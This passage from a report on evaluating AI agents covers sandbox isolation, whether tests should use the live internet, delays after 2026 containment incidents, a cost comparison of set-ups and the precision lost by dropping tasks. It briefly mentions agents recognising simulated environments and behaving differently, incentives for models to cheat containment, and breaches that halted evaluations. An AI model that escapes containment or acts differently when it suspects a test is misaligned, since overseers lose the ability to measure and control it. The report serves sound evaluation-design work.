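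| Wildcards such as `*.example.com` | Each site listed by name, or `"*"` for everything | A site spread over many subdomains | Nothing if each site is listed; with `"*"`, all limits on which public sites the agent can reach |

Naming individual sites takes more work than writing `"*"`, but it is the only exception in the table that adds no more access than the task needs. Evaluators can't grant the search exception to a single task, so if only a few tasks require the provider's search, they should run in a separate evaluation.

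Human participants can't work at `strict` either, because they would have no way to log in. They work at `standard` by default. Anyone comparing an agent's score with a human baseline should therefore check whether the humans had network access or computing power that the agent lacked.

Some losses in measured capability are easy to miss. Hawk replaces the task's list of permitted sites with the evaluation's list, and drops any site missing from the new list without an error. The agent's connections to those sites then fail, and the evaluators see a lower score. Some microVMs also can't run 32-bit programs or a browser's built-in sandbox. Running the reference solution at the final isolation level will catch many of these problems, but only if the solution uses the affected function.

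### Should tests of maximum capability use the live internet?

AISI justified opening the network in its July tests by arguing that agents should work under a real attacker's conditions. The argument has merit, because a test without internet access may understate what an attacker could do with the model. Some abilities also exist only in relation to the outside world. AISI tests how agents respond to hostile web content, for example, and many of its evaluations need services that it doesn't control. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) rejects a blanket network ban for tasks that include live lookup, and recommends dating such tasks and logging every source the agent retrieves.

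The objection is that the risk falls on other people, who have not agreed to take part and gain nothing directly from a more accurate score. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, accepts that closed tests can underestimate a model but argues that realism does not justify experimenting on other people's systems. It proposes starting with simulated networks and artificial targets, then moving to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. The model would have access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, and a person would approve any action that changes something. The article also proposes that someone outside the team measuring the model's maximum capability should have the authority to stop a test.

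This middle course is better than either extreme because evaluators can find out what the closed test lacks before they allow any outside access. They can equip a simulated network with the tools and manuals an attacker would use, run the test, and examine why agents fail. If agents keep failing because they lack a particular tool, the evaluators can add it. If agents need to practise on a live service, its owner may agree to let them target it. Open access is justified only for an ability that can't be tested in any of these ways, and only with live monitoring. One weakness of simulation is that agents can recognise an artificial environment and may behave differently in it.

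A simulated network must also improve as agents do. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She wants developers, researchers and governments to set minimum standards that remove models' incentive to cheat. Until then, evaluators will probably have to pay for containment again with each generation of models.

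### Delays after the incidents of 2026

Weak isolation can also make evaluators lose time, because a breach can stop unrelated work. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July 2026 while it dealt with its incidents. It has since published the conditions outside evaluators must meet, so it evidently expects such work to continue, but it is unclear whether every partner has resumed.

OpenAI's first interruption, in early July, ended before the company had closed every route to the internet. A much broader pause followed the training run of 20 September, and it is unclear whether that pause is over.

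During a halt, a developer has to delay a model or release it with less evidence about what it can do. Neither company has published what its delays cost.

### A budget for 200 tasks

Suppose a team wants to run 200 coding tasks five times each, for a total of 1,000 runs. It could use an open network with live monitoring, a sealed sandbox with a hosted model, or a full air gap with a model running on the team's own machines. The prices and times below are assumptions chosen to show which costs matter.

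In all three set-ups:

- The tasks and their tests already exist, staff time costs $100 an hour, and a run takes one hour.
- A run uses 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Dan and colleagues measured between 1.3 and 3.7 million per solved task for two open-weight models.
- A hosted model costs an average of $1 per million tokens, most of them repeated text that the provider charges for at a discount.
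- Acceptance tests take 20 hours.

The other assumptions differ by set-up:

- Preparing a task takes half an hour for the open network and two hours for the others. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours each, although they were checking flaws and not packaging software. Old or unusual programs take longer.
- On the open network, one person can watch 20 runs at once, and someone spends six minutes on every transcript looking for copied answers. In the other set-ups, someone spends six minutes on each of 200 transcripts.
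- Sandboxes cost 20 cents an hour on the open network and 30 cents when sealed. The air gap needs a separate sandbox machine for 500 hours at $1 an hour.
- The air gap also needs a model server for 500 hours at $20 an hour, 80 hours of work to build the isolated network, and 40 hours to carry material in and out.

| Cost | Open network, watched live | Sealed sandbox, hosted model | Full air gap |
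|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tasks | $10,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Model | $2,500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Sandboxes | $200 | $300 | $500 |
| Isolated network and transfers | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Acceptance tests and live monitoring | $7,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Reading transcripts | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **First evaluation** | **$29,700** | **$46,800** | **$66,500** |
| **Each later evaluation** | **$23,700** | **$10,800** | **$22,500** |

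The last row assumes that later evaluations reuse the prepared tasks and the isolated network, and that repairs take 40 hours each time. The sealed sandbox costs more at first but becomes cheaper by the third evaluation, when its total is $68,400, compared with $77,100 for the open network. That result depends heavily on the time spent reading transcripts. If a free automatic scanner replaced the reading in both set-ups, the sealed sandbox would not become cheaper until the seventh evaluation.

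Staff time is the largest cost in all three budgets, but a different model could change that. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, according to Terminal-Bench. A model that used 3.3 times as many tokens as the budget assumes would raise the hosted model's cost from $2,500 to about $8,300. If a halt left ten evaluators with nothing else to do for two weeks, it would cost $80,000, which is more than the first evaluation in any of the set-ups.

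Faulty tasks also waste money. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They include environment drift, caused by changes in outside software, among the ways benchmarks decay. On the tasks they changed, nearly 29% of the tokens in failed runs had gone into work that the corrected benchmark accepts as solvable. Repairs then lead to more spending. Under Terminal-Bench's current version rules, a change to the scorer only requires regrading old runs, but a change to the agent's environment requires rerunning them. Tightening the isolation after the first results may therefore double the cost of the runs.

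### What dropped tasks cost in precision

The budget assumes that all 200 tasks can work offline. If the team has to drop 15% of them, 170 remain, and the standard error at a 50% success rate rises from 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks.

This formula counts each task once, as if its five runs always gave the same result. Repeated runs differ, so averaging them reduces the standard error. In Dan and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, differences between tasks explained about 32% of the variation in outcomes, and 65% remained unexplained by the task, model or harness. If a third of the variation comes from the tasks and the rest from chance, five runs per task lower the standard error to about 2.4 points with 200 tasks and 2.6 with 170.

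The team could recover the lost precision by running each of the remaining 170 tasks about 11 times instead of five. That adds roughly 1,000 runs, which would cost less than $3,000 at the assumed prices for a hosted model and a sealed sandbox. But more runs can't correct for dropping the 30 tasks that need the internet, which changes what the test measures. If the agent would solve half of all 200 tasks but only 30% of those 30, its score rises to 53.5% without them. That shift is larger than the standard error, and the team also loses its only evidence of how the agent performs on tasks that need the internet.

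Whether 15% is realistic depends on the benchmark. Liu and Han dropped only 8 of the 500 tasks (1.6%) in SWE-bench Verified for needing a public web service. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a desktop computer, excluded 74 of OSWorld's 369 tasks (20%) after three reviewers checked whether each task relied on a live public service. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) turned off internet access for SWE-bench but left it on for Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks require it.

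Some tasks need the internet only during setup or scoring. SWE-Bench Pro V2 closes the network while the agent works and reopens it for scoring, because 32 of the 642 tasks download something at that stage. This keeps those tasks usable, but the agent's code also runs during scoring and could use the connection. Putting the files these tasks download in the scoring image would keep them usable without opening the network.
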